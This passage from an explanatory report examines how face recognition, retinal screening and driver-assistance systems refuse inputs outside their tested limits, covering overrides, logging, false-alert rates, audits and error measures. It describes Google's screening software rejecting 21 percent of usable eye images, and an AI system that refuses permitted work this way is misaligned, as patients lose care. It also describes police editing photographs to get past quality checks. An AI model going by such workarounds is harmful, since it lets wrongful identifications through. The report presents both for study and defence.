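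The operator and the person in front of the camera need different messages. Phillips and Przybocki make this point about a bank's voice recognition system, where a customer who fails to get in wants an immediate reason and the bank's owner wants details to consult later. At a gate, "Please face the camera" is enough for the person being checked. Showing them the exact limits could also help an impostor, and Phillips and colleagues warn that describing a system's limits may expose its inner workings. The measured angle and the limit should therefore appear only on the operator's screen.

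### Overrides and records

An operator needs some way to overrule a refusal, because the check can be wrong. If the pose software reports 38 degrees for a face that is clearly frontal, anyone who can see the picture can spot the mistake, and the developer can safely let the operator on duty correct it. But if the head really is turned, overruling the refusal would mean using the matcher in conditions nobody has tested. Whoever is responsible for approving the system's use should make that decision, not an investigator hoping for a lead.

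Research on deferral gives little guidance on overrides because it usually assigns each case to one decision-maker. According to *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), the person decides the deferred cases and plays no part in the rest. An override fits neither group, because a person orders the system to answer after it has refused. The result should always carry a label with the measured angle, so that a colleague who reads it later doesn't mistake it for an ordinary match. Having no override is also risky, because frustrated users may crop or edit a picture until the system accepts it, leaving no trace of the problem.

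For every refusal, the log should record the time, the software version, the condition exceeded, the measured value, the limit, the message shown and what the operator did next. For an override, the log should also record who authorised it and why. If one operator overrules nine alerts in ten and a colleague overrules one in ten, either the alerts or the training needs attention.

Examiners should enter their decision before their reasons. Phillips and colleagues, who reviewed research on human judgement, report that putting a judgement into words can interfere with making it.

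It is harder to decide whether to log a similarity score that nobody has seen. Without such scores, a developer can't find out whether the limit is too strict. But if the system calculates a score for every refused pair, it makes the comparison that Phillips and Przybocki would prohibit, and somebody may look the score up. The developer could instead rerun a sample of refused pairs outside the live system, once other evidence has established who the people are.

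### When most alerts are wrong

Even a fairly accurate check can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose operators run 10,000 searches, of which 2 percent, or 200, fall outside the stated conditions. A detector that catches 95 percent of these raises 190 correct alerts. If it also wrongly refuses 5 percent of the other 9,800 searches, it raises 490 false ones. Only 190 of the 680 alerts, or 28 percent, are then right. In general, if a share *π* of inputs is outside the limits, and the detector catches a share *d* of these and wrongly refuses a share *f* of the rest, then

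share of alerts that are right = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

The next table compares this detector with three alternatives:

| Caught | Wrongly refused | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share right | Missed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 190 | 490 | 28% | 10 |
| 100% | 5% | 200 | 490 | 29% | 0 |
| 95% | 1% | 190 | 98 | 66% | 10 |
| 80% | 1% | 160 | 98 | 62% | 40 |

Catching every bad input hardly changes the share of alerts that are right, because there are so few bad inputs. Cutting the rate of wrong refusals from 5 to 1 percent more than doubles that share and reduces the number of alerts from 680 to 288. At three minutes per alert, this saves almost 20 hours of work.

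The alerts also become less reliable as the pictures get better. If a new camera reduces the share of searches outside the limits from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, the first detector raises about 545 alerts, and fewer than 9 percent of them are right. The developer should then reset the cut-off, even though the detector is no worse.

Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore later warnings. Phillips and colleagues mention "cry-wolf" effects, in which people fail to act on weather warnings, and suggest that a little more information in the warning may help. An operator who finds that 72 percent of alerts are false has good reason to expect the next one to be false too. If operators therefore overrule 60 percent of the first detector's alerts without looking, it stops only 76 of the 200 bad searches. If they overrule just 10 percent of the alerts from the last detector in the table, it stops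 144, although it catches fewer bad searches before any overrides. These override rates are invented, but an organisation can find its actual rates in the log.

*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) summarises visual search research that found people miss more targets when the targets make up 10 percent or less of what they see. Other researchers have found this effect in trained airport screeners and in breast cancer screening. An officer who handles refused travellers is in a similar position, because nearly all of these travellers are who they claim to be.

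### Whether a person can do better

Handing over a case makes sense if the person is more likely to be right than the system. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) shows that when both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the best possible rule is to defer if the person's chance of being right exceeds the model's confidence in its most likely answer. Many descriptions of human oversight assume the person is more likely to be right.

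Human judgment of unfamiliar faces is often unreliable. Hua and colleagues report that the average person has an error rate of 20 to 30 percent in standard tests, even in good conditions, and that a change of viewpoint makes the task harder. Some professionals do no better than people who have never tried the task, and experienced staff can miss many fraudulent passports. In a study that Howard and colleagues cite, people comparing one face with eight candidates chosen by an algorithm were right less than 70 percent of the time. Trained forensic face examiners do reliably better than novices, but they may spend weeks or months on a case.

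In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the matcher got 30 of the 200 non-frontal pairs wrong. If the operator refuses all 200 and sends them to untrained staff with a 20 to 30 percent error rate, the staff would get 40 to 60 wrong, and probably more because the heads are turned. Refusing the pairs would then increase the number of errors. An examiner with a 10 percent error rate would get 20 wrong. Before choosing a fallback, an organisation should test the people who will receive the cases on the same kinds of pairs that the system refuses.

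People may also struggle with the same inputs as the machine. In the wildlife experiment, participants who did not see the model's prediction were right on 66.3 percent of the pictures the model got right but only 50.5 percent of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. For a person and a face matcher to do better together than either does alone, the person has to correct the matcher's errors and accept its answer when their own is wrong. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* calls the results of the few studies of such teams "far from ideal".

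The mix of refused cases can also affect reviewers' accuracy. Pesenti and colleagues found that when one class was rare in the training data, three common deferral methods passed a disproportionate share of that class to reviewers. They also asked 226 people to sort 150 deferred pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Participants correctly identified 72 percent of the smooth galaxies when half the pictures were smooth, 62 percent when 90 percent were smooth, and 79 percent when only 10 percent were. After a long run of one answer, participants seem to have doubted themselves and switched to the other.

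This is the opposite of the result in visual search, where people miss the rare item. Feedback may explain the difference. The galaxy sorters got none and may have expected a roughly even split. In Fysh and Bindemann's third experiment, students got feedback at first, so they could learn that almost every pair showed the same person. On pairs labelled "unresolved", they then recognised 88 percent of same-person pairs but only 40 percent of different-person pairs. The second figure is rough because each student saw only one such pair in each third of the test. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning reviewers that the mix may be uneven. At a border, such a warning could lead officers to turn away fewer honest travellers but miss more impostors.

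Reviewers do not reliably notice when a case is beyond them. Phillips and colleagues applied their knowledge limits principle to people and found that people only partly meet it. Most people misjudge their ability relative to others, and even experts are poor at predicting their own accuracy. People are better at judging their confidence in a particular decision. In a study of face perception, participants' estimates of their own ability were unreliable but fell as the task got harder.

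The face-matching experiments show that a person's confidence can be a weak signal of accuracy. Before seeing the matcher's verdict, participants in Hua and colleagues' study were right 57 percent of the time when they said they were guessing and 74 percent when they said "definitely", their most confident answer. Barragan and colleagues found that masks cut reviewers' accuracy from about 80 percent to between 63 and 70 percent but left their average confidence unchanged. An examiner therefore needs stated conditions as well as their own sense of confidence, and the right to answer "cannot tell".

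When a system can't reliably compare two faces, taking a new picture is often better than sending the same pictures to a human examiner. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), a study of medical language models, separates asking for more information about a patient from handing the case to a clinician, because a simple choice between answering and abstaining doesn't distinguish the two. In face recognition, a new frontal photograph can give the matcher a kind of comparison it was tested on, whereas an examiner who receives two profile pictures has no more information than the matcher had. At a gate or a bank, the system should therefore ask for a new picture first and call a person only if that fails. With an old street-camera picture, a retake may be impossible, which leaves only the examiner. If the examiner can't tell whether the faces match either, the case should end without an identification.

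## Refusals in police work, clinics and cars

Some investigators have continued searches that should have ended without an identification. In April 2017 a camera in a New York pharmacy filmed someone apparently stealing beer. The face was partly hidden and heavily pixelated, and the New York Police Department's (NYPD's) face search returned no useful candidates. A detective thought the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so the department searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead. Detectives picked someone from the new list of candidates, and officers eventually made an arrest for petty larceny.

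A good photograph of Harrelson would pass any check for blur, pose or lighting, and no measurement of the picture could reveal its only fault, which was that it showed the wrong man. A written rule that the probe image must show the person the police are looking for would have excluded it, but the detectives would have had to apply that rule themselves.

### Sketches and edited photographs

By 2019, at least half a dozen US police departments allowed face recognition searches using sketches based on a witness's description. Klum, Han and colleagues had tested such searches in *Sketch Based Face Recognition* (2013), using a commercial matcher from Cognitec, whose software UK police use. For each sketch, the matcher listed the 200 most similar faces in a database of 10,000. The list included the right person for 4.1 percent of sketches by forensic artists and 6.7 percent of composites. A list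 of 200 faces picked at random would include the right person 2 percent of the time.

NIST got better results with sketches in 2014, when the best software placed the right person among the top 50 of 640,000 in about 27 percent of searches. But the artist drew those sketches while looking at the mugshots, so they probably resembled the photographs much more than a sketch from a witness's memory would. The NYPD tried sketches and concluded that they do not work. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, also doubted them but still allowed them.

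NYPD detectives also edited photographs. They pasted a male model's closed lips over a suspect's open mouth, replaced closed eyes with open ones from the internet, and mirrored half a face to make a whole one. In one case they used an editing tool to create a left cheek and an entire chin. They sometimes merged photographs of two people who looked alike. They also used 3D modelling software to turn a face towards the camera, filling in the hidden side partly from the measurements of an average face.

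These edits defeat a scope check because the check measures the file it receives. The table uses invented starting values to show how this could happen. Its last row describes ordinary enlargement.

| Original picture | Edit | What the check finds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head turned 50° | Rotate the face with a 3D model | Yaw near 0° | The real appearance of the far side |
| Chin and one cheek hidden | Draw them in | Nothing covered | The suspect's chin and cheek |
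| Eyes closed | Paste in someone else's | Eyes open | The suspect's eyes |
| 20 pixels between the eyes | Enlarge the picture four times | 80 pixels | Detail the camera never recorded |

After the edit, the matcher computes a similarity score from both original and added features, without indicating which are which. The score can still be high when 40 percent of the face comes from other people. The additions may even be the reason, since a pasted mouth could resemble the mouth of somebody in the database.

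A refusal that gives its reason can make this worse. If an alert reports a yaw of 50 degrees and a limit of 10, an honest operator can look for a better picture, but an impatient one can work out which edit to make. Hiding the measurements would deprive honest operators of useful information, so it is better to protect the check against edited pictures. The system can measure the original file before anyone opens it in an editor, store those measurements, and show them beside every later result. It can also store a hash, a short code calculated from the file that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. An operator could still edit a picture before uploading it, so the force also needs a record of where each file came from.

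Some editing may be legitimate. A developer who wants to accept faces rotated by software can test the editor and the matcher together on pictures with known identities. The test must include pairs of different people, because filling in a face with average features could make strangers look more alike. Without such a test, an edited picture is outside the tested conditions even when every measurement falls within the limits.

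The NYPD treated search results as leads and required further investigation before an arrest, but its guide did not specify how much. In one case, officers put a man in a line-up solely because of a search result, and a witness then identified him. That identification was weaker evidence than it looked, because the software had selected the man for his resemblance to the suspect, and a witness is likely to pick an innocent man by mistake if he resembles the suspect.

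### Blurred faces and group photographs

In a November report, UK police inspectors found that some users had uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces to the face search system, which made reliable matches less likely, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The Home Office had requested the inspection because of the bias at issue in the dispute over the match threshold, according to its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*.

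A match threshold is a poor substitute for a scope check here. It applies only after the comparison, so a user who gets an empty result can't tell whether the person is absent from the database or the picture was too blurred. If a picture shows two people, the software may also return a candidate for the bystander. A face counter could stop the search until the user selects one face. The software needs a tested limit for blur, since a slightly blurred picture may still work well.

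The database has some rules for probe images. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) cites a user guide under which a probe should be no larger than 500 kilobytes, be in one of four file formats and, ideally, show the person facing forward. Software can enforce the limits on size and format, but the word "ideally" leaves the angle of the head to the user's judgment. Software could therefore reject a sharp frontal photograph of 600 kilobytes and accept a small picture of someone in profile.

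The police rely on operators and investigators to catch what the software misses. But Bot Mutiny reports that the inspectors found some investigators did not know the results were intelligence and not evidence. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action.

An investigator who receives only a name and a custody photograph can't take the quality of the probe into account. The operator should pass on the original probe, its measurements and any warning with the candidate. Poor records also make later review harder. According to CaraComp, the inspectors found that police do not always log their searches, so someone could become a suspect without any record of why.

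Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, responded that the police remain committed to using it ethically and proportionately. Pete Fussey, a University of Southampton professor and former police adviser on the technology, said the law requires meaningful human scrutiny but that the report gives examples of investigators accepting the computer's suggestions without further checks.

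### Custody photographs that no search can find

A poor reference image can cause a failure that nobody notices. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found that a "sizeable portion" of the custody photographs Police Scotland took between 2019 and 2024 are not searchable in the UK database. A software fault had saved them below the recommended minimum size of 20 kilobytes, and further compression made them unsuitable for face search.

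Suppose police arrest and photograph a man in 2021, and a street camera films him committing a burglary in 2024. An officer submits a perfect picture from the camera, but the search can't find him because his custody photograph is not in the searchable collection. The result looks the same as it would for someone the police had never met, so the officer may reasonably conclude that the burglar has no record.

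The same problem may be widespread. Only 16 million of the UK database's 19 million custody photographs were searchable. Searches therefore missed about one photograph in six, though many people have several photographs in the database and the review does not attribute the whole gap to poor quality. If the search page showed how many photographs it had not compared, the officer would know that an empty result is weak evidence that the missing man has no record, though this would not identify him.

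The Commissioner warned against a quick technical fix. If software can't fully restore the compressed pictures, the "restored" versions may be unreliable, a danger similar to that of the NYPD's invented chins. New photographs would avoid this, but the police can take them only when the person is next in custody. According to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*, Police Scotland said it knew about the problem and would consider the review's recommendations, which included improving the resolution before joining a new national matching service.

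Police Scotland had earlier warnings about image resolution. The *Audit and Assurance Review of the use of the Facial Search functionality*, by Scotland's police inspectorate, HMICS, used the term "facial search" instead of "facial recognition" because police images in Scotland and in the wider UK database had low resolution.

The Commissioner calculated that only about 2 percent of Police Scotland's face searches in 2023–24 produced a match. That figure combines searches of two databases. Searches of the main police database produced 57 leads from 3,813 probes (1.5 percent), while searches of a database of child abuse images produced 24 from 193 (12 percent).

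The inspectorate's 74 percent for the UK counts every search that returned at least one face, while the far lower Scottish rate appears to count leads that remained after a person had examined the candidates. If the software had returned candidates for half of the Scottish searches of the main database, for example, staff would have rejected every candidate in 97 percent of those searches.

Some of these candidates are easy to reject. The Commissioner describes how the software might suggest a young Black woman with a full head of hair when the probe shows an older bald white man. Returning a stranger of the same age, sex and ethnicity as the person in the probe is much more dangerous, and the face-matching experiments discussed earlier suggest that many reviewers would accept the match.

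Police Scotland can't easily find out how many searches failed because of poor pictures. It had not collected data on the accuracy or usefulness of its searches. In most areas, a supervisor has to approve each search request, but there is no record of rejected requests. Under the force's rules, staff must also delete a probe picture within 48 hours if it produces no match. This protects the people in the pictures, but it removes the evidence needed to set a better quality limit. The force could delete the picture and keep only its measurements, such as yaw and eye distance.

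### An eye test that can decline to answer

Refusal is more orderly in medical screening. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and early treatment can prevent blindness. The software IDx-DR looks for this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, in photographs of the retina. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in 2018 for use without an eye specialist to interpret the pictures. It gives one of three results: the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see a specialist, the patient does not and should be screened again in a year, or the pictures are not good enough to analyse.

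In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested software for detecting diabetic retinopathy at ten US primary care sites. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after a short training course. When the software rejected a picture, the staff took another, and if that did not help, they used drops to widen the pupils. About a quarter of participants needed the drops.

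An independent centre was able to grade 852 participants from its own, more detailed photographs. IDx-DR gave a result for 819 of them, a coverage of 96.1 percent:

| IDx-DR result | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Refer to a specialist | 173 | 65 |
| Return in a year | 25 | 556 |

It therefore detected 87 percent of people with the disease and cleared 90 percent of those without it. Its selective risk, counting both missed cases and false alarms, was 11 percent.

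These accuracy figures exclude the 33 refusals. If all 33 people had the disease, the software would have detected only 75 percent of those who had it. But the refusals did less harm than missed diagnoses would have, because IDx-DR did not classify these patients as healthy. They could still go to a specialist, and the harm from refusing them depended on how easily they could reach one.

The refusal rate was also low because staff could retake a poor picture immediately and because eye drops removed one common cause of poor pictures. A clinic that lacks eye drops, a dark room or time for retakes should expect more refusals from the same software.

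### A fifth of the pictures in Thailand

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) describe this happening with a different system. They observed and interviewed staff at 11 clinics in Thailand that were using Google's software to screen for diabetic retinopathy. Before the software arrived, nurses sent photographs of patients' eyes to a specialist elsewhere, and patients could wait up to ten weeks for a result. The software was supposed to give an answer within minutes.

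In the first six months it refused 393 of 1,838 images, or 21 percent. The developers had set a high standard for image quality to reduce the risk of a wrong assessment. But pupils shrink in bright light, which makes the retina harder to photograph, and only two of the clinics had a dedicated room that staff could darken. The nurses also had long queues and little time to perfect each picture.

The share of patients affected may have been higher than 21 percent. If each patient had one image per eye, the share would have been 21 percent if poor images always came in pairs, and 43 percent if each refused image came from a different patient. Comparing the 21 percent directly with IDx-DR's 3.9 percent is also misleading, because the IDx-DR figure is the share of people without a result after staff had tried again.

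Nurses found the refusals frustrating because they could often read the images themselves. One told the researchers that some images were blurry, but "I can still read it". Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing rejected images. Like detectives looking for a suspect, they were under pressure to get an image past the check, though their motive was very different.

Under the study's original rules, a patient with an unreadable image had to see an eye specialist at another site on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. For some patients this meant a long journey and a day without pay. Some nurses feared causing this hardship and discouraged patients from joining the study, so those patients would not appear in any count of refused images.

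Slow internet connections also delayed screening. Each picture could take more than a minute to upload, and when one clinic lost its connection for two hours, it screened only about 100 patients instead of the usual 200. With a quality check on the clinic's own computer, staff could have learned that a picture needed retaking without waiting for it to upload.

The nurse's remark does not show that the quality limit was too strict. Nurses can misread these pictures, for example by missing a small spot of bleeding in a retina that looks generally healthy. To find out whether the limit was too strict, specialists would have to examine the same patients with better equipment and compare their findings with the nurses' opinions and the answers the software withheld.

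The research team changed the fallback instead. Eye specialists began to review the refused pictures together with the patients' medical records, and only some patients then had to travel. Suppose 200 in every 1,000 patients have an unreadable image, and a specialist can clear three quarters of them this way. The number who travel because of an unreadable image falls from 200 to 50, with no change to the software. The reviews take up more of the specialists' time, which was already scarce, but a few minutes of it may save a patient a whole day.

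### A driving system that may not notice fog

A clinic can send a patient home without a result, but driving software can't simply stop controlling a car at motorway speed. Tesla sells driver-assistance software called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver remains responsible. It depends entirely on cameras. When fog, dust or glare obscures their view, the software is supposed to detect this and warn the driver.

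The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether Tesla's FSD detects poor visibility and warns the driver in time. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarises the first stage, which began in October 2024 with four reported crashes and ended in March 2026 with nine. One person had died and another had been injured. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's replies to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

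The agency then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall request. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026), up from 2.4 million in the first stage. Calculating an accident rate from the nine crashes would require the distance driven with FSD in poor visibility. The count may also be too low, since Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently.

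In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA asks Tesla how long it takes from the obstruction first coming into view to the software recognising it, from recognition to the alert, and from the alert to the software handing over control. NHTSA also asks which conditions the software will continue to drive in, which will make it hand over, and which it cannot recognise. With the last question, NHTSA is asking for the software's knowledge limits in visibility.

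The delays matter because a correct warning can come too late. If a hazard becomes visible at a distance *d*, the car travels at a steady speed *v*, and the software needs a time *t*₁ to recognise the problem and *t*₂ to issue an alert, the driver has

*d*/*v* − *t*₁ − *t*₂

seconds before reaching the hazard. At 30 metres per second, or about 67 miles per hour, a stopped car that emerges from fog 90 metres ahead is three seconds away. If recognition takes 1.5 seconds and the alert another 0.5, the driver has one second to look up, understand and brake. A car at that speed can't stop in one second even if the driver reacts instantly.

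A visibility check could warn the driver when the car enters fog, perhaps ten seconds before a stopped car comes into view. This early warning is the main advantage of a scope check over an error detector in a moving car. Glare is harder to warn about early because it can appear suddenly when the road bends towards the sun.

The software also has to judge the cameras' visibility from their own pictures. Fog that hides a stopped car can leave an image with few edges and little contrast, much like an image of some empty roads. Radar would give some independent evidence of an obstacle that the cameras had missed, and a disagreement between the two could be a warning sign, but Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. The agency has asked Tesla for everything connected with an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a system that relies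 on cameras alone.

Tesla started work on an update to its detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. NHTSA reports that, by Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It might not have prevented those three, and the analysis implies that the other six would probably have happened anyway. Tesla has said publicly that a newer method, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates the camera's problems with glare. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had introduced the method or in which cars. Glare is only one of the conditions under investigation, and better processing of bright light might not help in thick dust.

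In 2024 Tesla made its "FSD Degraded" alert less noticeable by changing its colour from red to yellow and removing the chime, and NHTSA has asked why. A driver who is looking away from the screen can miss a silent yellow alert, and missing it matters most in fog. There was still a case for making the alerts less annoying if most of them were false. The agency has also asked for counts of correct, false and missed detections, and for any changes intended to reduce false alarms and needless braking. Those figures would show whether such changes also led to more missed warnings.

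Tesla's public statements set no such limits. The letter quotes a company post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and one by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that it "can operate in all conditions". A footnote on Tesla's website does state that the driver must actively supervise. But a driver who believes the posts has little reason to take over when fog appears, so the claims weaken the car's only fallback. The agency asked Tesla whether these and other statements match what the software can do, and gave it until 12 August 2026 to answer.

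### Who pays for a refusal

The cases differ on what the system or its users checked, who could overrule a refusal, what happened next and who bore the cost:

| Case | What was checked | Who could override | Fallback | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYPD searches | The edited or substituted picture | Detectives, by changing the picture | Another search, then investigation | People wrongly suspected |
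| UK police probes | File format and size, then the match score | Users, who judged picture quality themselves | An operator, then an investigator | People wrongly suspected, and victims when a search fails |
| Scottish custody photographs | Whether the file was suitable for face search | Nobody at the time of the search | None, because the gap was invisible | Victims of crimes that police might have solved |
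| IDx-DR trial | Image quality | Nobody, but staff could retake the picture | Another picture, eye drops, then a specialist | Patients, mostly in extra minutes |
| Thai clinics | Image quality | Nobody at first, then specialists reviewing the image | A journey to a specialist, later a remote review | Patients and nurses |
| Tesla FSD | Camera visibility, from the cameras' own images | The driver, by taking over | The driver, within seconds | Drivers, passengers and other road users |

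In most of these cases, a badly set check mainly harmed people other than those who chose how strict it should be. Patients could lose a day's wages when their retinal images failed the high standard set by Google's developers, and a person could be arrested because a detective had searched with an actor's photograph. An organisation can reduce this problem by asking nurses, patients or drivers how a refusal would affect them before it sets the limit, and by checking again once the system is in use.

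As in the kiosk example, how strict a system should be also depends on what happens after it refuses. In the IDx-DR trial, a false refusal often meant taking one more photograph, so a strict quality check did little harm. In Thailand, a similar refusal could mean a day's travel, which justified either a looser limit or, as the researchers chose, a better fallback. In a car, a false alarm takes a moment of the driver's attention, but a late alarm can lead to a death, so the warning should come early, as long as false alarms stay rare.

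## Testing the refusals and documenting the limits

An organisation can justify how strict a limit is only if someone has measured how often the system refuses inputs it should answer and how often it answers inputs it should refuse. An ordinary accuracy test doesn't measure either rate, because testers usually choose pictures that suit the system and leave out the ones it rejects.

### A procedure for auditors

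An auditor could test the imaginary kiosk matcher, with its tested range of 15 degrees of yaw, as follows:

1. Record the versions of the matcher, the checks and the camera, along with every threshold, and write down the highest acceptable failure rates before seeing any results.
2. Build an inside set of pictures that meet every stated condition and show people whose identities are known. Include some pictures close to the limits and some that combine difficulties, such as a yaw of 14 degrees with slight blur.
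3. Photograph the same people for an outside set, breaking one condition at a time, first by a little and then by a lot.
4. Add several kinds of outside input that the developers don't know about, such as cartoons, silicone masks or pictures with two colours swapped.
5. Run every picture through the complete system, and record whether it answered, which check refused and what message appeared.
6. Follow a sample of refused cases to the end, to see whether a new picture or an examiner resolved them.
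7. Report false refusals and missed limits for each condition, and the matcher's errors on the pictures it accepted.

The true angles have to come from a source outside the system, such as cameras fixed at known positions. If the auditor sorts the pictures with the kiosk's own pose software, a profile misclassified as frontal will end up in the inside set, and the test will miss the error. Both sets should also show the same people, because otherwise a difference in refusals could come from the faces rather than the angle. To test a condition that isn't visible in the picture, the auditor can submit a perfect photograph with a 12-year-old reference image and see whether the system checks the dates.

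The fourth step is needed because developers can build a check for any input they expect. The network that learned to reject cups and skyscrapers also rejected bottles but accepted hamsters, and a test with only bottles would have made it look reliable. Once the auditor has reported a result on cartoons, the developers can add a check for them. That improves the product, but testing on cartoons no longer shows how it handles unexpected inputs, so the next audit needs a different kind of input.

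The table shows invented results for 2,000 inside pictures and 400 outside pictures of each kind:

| Check | False refusals | Missed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Yaw | 60 (3%) | 28 (7%) |
| Blur | 80 (4%) | 100 (25%) |
| Covering of the face | 40 (2%) | 60 (15%) |
| Number of faces | 10 (0.5%) | 8 (2%) |
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs, on the held-back kinds | 20 (1%) | 260 (65%) |

No single check refuses more than 4 percent of good pictures, but together they refuse 10.5 percent if no picture fails two of them. The total rate of missed limits, 23 percent, is less useful because the auditor could have made it far lower by including more pictures with two faces and fewer cartoons. Splitting each figure by distance from the limit also helps. If 25 of the 28 missed heads had turned by 16 to 20 degrees, the pose software is a little imprecise, but if they were profiles, something is broken. To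 show that the system misses fewer than 1 percent of profiles, an auditor needs to test about 300 of them with no misses, by the binomial bound used earlier for thresholds.

NIST (2025) independently tests pose and defect software, but its tests don't cover the limit an operator has set, the message on the screen or the fallback. A good NIST result for the pose estimator therefore doesn't replace testing the kiosk.

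Artificial faces can help when pictures from outside a model's design conditions are hard to collect. For *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, Geradts (2026) generated 4,991 fictional people, placed each in 13 everyday scenes and degraded the results to look like security-camera stills and video. With such images, an auditor knows every identity and can vary one defect at a time. But the image generator made some groups too uniform. Geradts had to remove 70 percent of the West African candidates as near-duplicates, compared with 26 percent of the Northern European ones. Using a second generator roughly halved the measured difference between groups. Geradts therefore recommends including at least one set of real faces in any such test.

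### When to test again

An update can widen or narrow a matcher's limits, so a new matcher needs new tests even if it is more accurate on average. Of the eight face recognition systems Geradts tested, the newest was the most accurate on high-quality scenes and camera stills but showed the largest differences between groups on video. When the UK bought a replacement for its police database software, the Home Office had the new algorithm tested independently first and planned a separate trial in police work to follow.

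A new camera can change the measured blur and brightness of every picture even though the matcher stays the same. A change in who uses the system is easier to overlook. If an airline that carries mostly retired passengers moves into the terminal, more travellers will wear glasses, and a check for covered faces may start refusing them.

An operator does not need to repeat the whole audit each time. The auditor can keep a fixed collection of pictures to compare quickly with the last version, and collect new ones only for whatever has changed. Between audits, the refusal log can reveal some changes. If a kiosk that normally refuses 5 percent of travellers starts refusing 9 percent, either the pictures or the checks have changed. A steady rate is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a rise in false refusals can offset a fall in correct ones.

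### Counting refusals as failures

Suppose a gate's matcher fails to recognise 100 of 10,000 honest travellers, the same rate as in the quality-score example. The operator adds a check that refuses the worst 5 percent of pictures, and the matcher's error rate on the rest falls to 0.3 percent. If the refused travellers get no second attempt, 500 fail at the check and about 29 at the matcher, so the overall failure rate rises from 1 percent to 5.3 percent. The operator could still report that errors have dropped by more than two thirds by counting only the matcher's errors.

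The matcher would have recognised about 429 of the 500 refused travellers from their first pictures. If fewer than that are recognised on the second attempt, the check leaves more travellers unrecognised than there would have been without it.

The international standard for biometric testing, ISO/IEC 19795-1, has separate measures for this. The failure-to-acquire rate (FTA) is the share of attempts that give the matcher nothing usable, including pictures that fail a quality check. The failure-to-enrol rate (FTE) is the share of people for whom the system can't create a reference image or template in the first place. The false non-match rate (FNMR) covers only comparisons that the matcher completed, whereas the false reject rate (FRR) also covers failed captures. When each person gets one attempt,

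FRR = FTA + (1 − FTA) × FNMR

In the example, this is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.003, or 5.3 percent. If another 2 percent of people can't enrol, the share who can't use the gate rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.053, or 7.2 percent.

Refusals also make the other error rate, the false accept rate, look better. This rate is the share of impostor attempts that succeed, and it equals (1 − FTA) times the false match rate, so a gate that refuses everybody has a false accept rate of zero. An operator should therefore always publish both error rates together. A confidence check refuses people after the matcher has compared the faces, so its refusals do not appear in the failure-to-acquire rate (FTA), and the auditor has to add them to the honest attempts that failed.

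The choice of measure can decide whether a system passes. *Report of the Ad Hoc Group on Demographic Variability* (Busch, Doersch and colleagues, 2024), written for the ISO working group on face image quality, cites a best-practice limit for automated border control of a 5 percent false reject rate at a false accept rate of 0.1 percent. The gate in the example looks excellent when judged by its false non-match rate of 0.3 percent, but its false reject rate is above that limit.

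Testers sometimes leave out refusals without meaning to. One system Geradts tested, a commercial product that forensic laboratories use, found no face in 22 percent of the images at its default setting for the smallest acceptable distance between the eyes. A lower setting cut this to 3.3 percent. Most of the missed images were small faces from security cameras and video, where matching is hardest, so a tester who kept the default would have excluded the difficult cases and measured accuracy on the rest. Geradts wants every validation report to state the face-finder settings and the failure-to-enrol rate for each group. Geradts adds that when the software fails on an image, a human examiner often has to rely on that same image.

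### Who the system refuses

An average refusal rate of 5 percent could hide a rate of 2 percent in one group and 20 percent in another. In *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures*, Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025) tested OFIQ, the open-source quality program, for differences between groups. They ran all its measures on four collections of photographs and compared the scores by age, gender and skin tone. Because software can't reliably judge skin tone from a picture, they labelled 902 people by hand on a ten-step scale. Most measures, including the overall quality score, showed no clear difference between groups. The exceptions were the average brightness of the face and its dynamic range (the spread between dark and light), which both gave lower scores to darker skin.

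These exceptions follow from how brightness measures work. The draft standard counted a face as underexposed if many of its pixels had a brightness between 0 and 25 on a scale of 0 to 255. In the same good light, dark skin can have more of these pixels than pale skin. A kiosk that relies on such a measure may tell a traveller to find better lighting when the lighting is fine, and the next picture will fail too. Such a limit breaks the basic rule that a scope check should measure only the condition it checks for.

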